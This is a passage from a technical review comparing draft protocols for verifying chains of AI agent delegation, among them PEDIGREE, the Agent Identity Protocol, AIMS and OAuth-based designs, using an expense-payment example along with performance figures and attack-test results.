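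This would help a company's network decide whether an agent belongs to someone in research or to a guest. It would be less useful for paying the hotel bill. The finance department might own both the expense agent and the subagent, so their credentials would show finance as the owner no matter which employee made the claim. The payments tool would have no information about the expense agent's part in the request or the limits that agent set. Ni and Liu leave open whether an agent inherits its user's permissions.

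#### PEDIGREE

Rampalli (2026), in *PEDIGREE* (revision 00, 25 April 2026), gives every agent in the chain its own signed token. Each parent signs its child's token, which lists the tokens above it and contains the child's public key, its scopes and a more detailed policy called a mandate. The child's scopes must be a subset of the parent's, and its token can't outlast the parent's. The mandate has to satisfy this rule:

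```
for every action a and resource r:
  if the child's mandate permits (a, r), the parent's mandate permits (a, r)
```

If the expense agent's mandate allows payments of up to 500 euros for approved claims, the agent could give the subagent a mandate to pay up to 180 euros for R-5530, but not one to pay 600. Policy-analysis software can prove that one mandate is narrower than another if they are written in certain policy languages, including Amazon's Cedar. A request must also stay within a ceiling that the operator sets for all agents, which limits the effect of a mistake in one mandate.

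The payments tool verifies every token in the chain and repeats the subset checks. In the earlier example, it would find `claims:read` in the subagent's token and reject the payment. The token chain is much stronger evidence than a list of actors, but the tool needs all the parent tokens to verify it. A later draft, *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, revision 05, 6 July 2026), states that verification works offline only if those tokens travel with the request. The payments tool also needs a trustworthy copy of the originating company's key, and must check separately that the caller holds its own key, for example with a WIMSE proof token.

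In the first revision of PEDIGREE, a parent that creates a child token adds its own token's unique identifier (`jti`) to the list of parents, but the verification rules compare that list with each parent's `sub`. Software that followed both instructions would normally reject valid chains. Rampalli acknowledges that PEDIGREE also doesn't yet require services to refuse requests when their revocation data is too old. The IETF agenda for July listed PEDIGREE under proposed work that WIMSE hadn't adopted.

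#### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which keeps the whole chain in one token. The employee's system signs the first block, and each agent that delegates adds another, signed with its own key. It uses Biscuit, an existing token format that lets a holder add restrictions but not remove them. For the hotel bill, the token might contain:

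```
Block 0, signed by the employee's system
  to: expense agent    may: claims:read, payments:create   max depth: 3
Block 1, signed by the expense agent
  to: hotel subagent   may: claims:read
  context: "read Lisbon hotel bill"
```

The payments tool evaluates all the blocks together. If the subagent adds a block that allows payments, or just requests a payment, the check fails because Block 1 doesn't allow payments. The expense agent can create Block 1 without contacting a server, and a subagent can use its public key as its name. This would suit a subagent that finishes before SPIRE could register it.

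The payments tool doesn't have to contact an authorization server for each request, but it may have to fetch the public keys of organisations it hasn't dealt with before. In Prakash's design, it does this over the web. A thief can replay a stolen token until it expires unless the connection provides other protection.

AIP tokens can include a budget, but the verifier doesn't keep a running total. If the expense agent had a 500-dollar budget, it could give five subagents 500 dollars each, and all five tokens would be valid. The runtime, which is the program that runs the agents, has to detect that they have spent 2,500 dollars in total. Rampalli criticises AIP for leaving this to the runtime, but the PEDIGREE draft doesn't describe a running total either.

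Rampalli also claims that AIP could miss an attacker who swaps in a parent from another chain, because AIP doesn't recheck earlier blocks. This seems wrong, since the verifier in Prakash's worked example checks every signature from the first block onward.

Another proposal, IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), stays closer to existing practice. The authorization server signs a record of each delegation and puts the records in the access token. The table compares what the payments tool would receive from each design.

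| Design | What the payments tool can verify at the third hop | Does it have to contact an issuer? |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The authorization server vouches for the employee, the subagent and any listed earlier agents | No, if the token is a JWT and the tool has the server's keys |
| Dual-identity credential | The subagent's name and its owner | Apparently not, if the tool has the issuer's keys |
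| PEDIGREE | Each delegation, and that each agent's permissions fit within its parent's | Only if the parent tokens don't come with the request |
| Agent Identity Protocol | Each delegation, and that no agent widened its permissions | No, apart from fetching unfamiliar public keys |
| OAuth Chain Delegation | The authorization server's signed record of each delegation | Apparently not, but agents need the server for every delegation |

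Reece's draft isn't in the table because it only sets requirements. Rampalli compares PEDIGREE with the first nine requirements and finds that it only partly meets the second, which is verification without a prior agreement between the two companies. A company that has never dealt with example.com still needs some reason to trust the first key in the chain.

### How AIP performed

Prakash built AIP in Python and Rust and tested both versions on one laptop. With three delegation blocks, a token was about 1.5 KB in Python and took 0.32 milliseconds to verify. In Rust, it was about 1.7 KB and took 0.52 milliseconds. Each further block added 340 to 380 bytes, so a token with the recommended maximum of five blocks fits easily in an HTTP header.

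| Test | Without AIP | Added by AIP |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tool call, single-hop token | 0.30 ms | 0.22 ms |
| MCP tool call, chained token | 0.30 ms | 0.18 ms |
| Two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 2,747 ms | 2.35 ms |

The last result is an average of only ten runs, but the model took so much longer than AIP that more runs would hardly change the conclusion. The tests didn't include network delays between companies, such as the time to fetch an unfamiliar key. Fetching a key could easily take longer than verification, though a service would need to do it only occasionally.

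Prakash also made 600 attempts to defeat the checks, 100 for each of six attacks, and AIP rejected them all. An ordinary signed JWT stopped four of the attacks, including forgery and the use of an expired token. It did not stop the other two, in which an agent exceeded the delegation limit or left out the reason for delegating.

These results show that the software enforces its rules, but they give little evidence of how well AIP would resist a determined attacker. Repeating the same forbidden request 100 times adds little to the first test. Only AIP caught two of the attacks, and both broke rules that AIP defines and an ordinary JWT doesn't have. Prakash didn't test OAuth token exchange, where an authorization server could also enforce a depth limit, and lists a comparison with OAuth as future work.

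The paper's criticism of AIMS is also partly out of date. Prakash cites revision 00, from March, and reports that its authorization section read "TODO Security". By July, revision 03 had a ten-part authorization section that included transaction tokens and cross-domain access. Token exchange can also record the original chain in nested `act` claims if the server includes them, although Prakash writes that it leaves no such record.

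One of Prakash's objections still applies. An agent that follows AIMS can't narrow an OAuth token itself and has to ask an authorization server for a new one. The IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (July 2026) similarly notes that AIMS identifies the need for detailed delegation rules but leaves them to OAuth.

For the expense agent, asking the server is probably worth the trouble. The request takes little time compared with a call to a language model, and example.com can stop a chain in one place by having the server refuse the next exchange. AIP has no working revocation system and relies instead on tokens that last less than an hour. Its design, like PEDIGREE's, makes more sense when agents from several companies work together without a shared authorization server.
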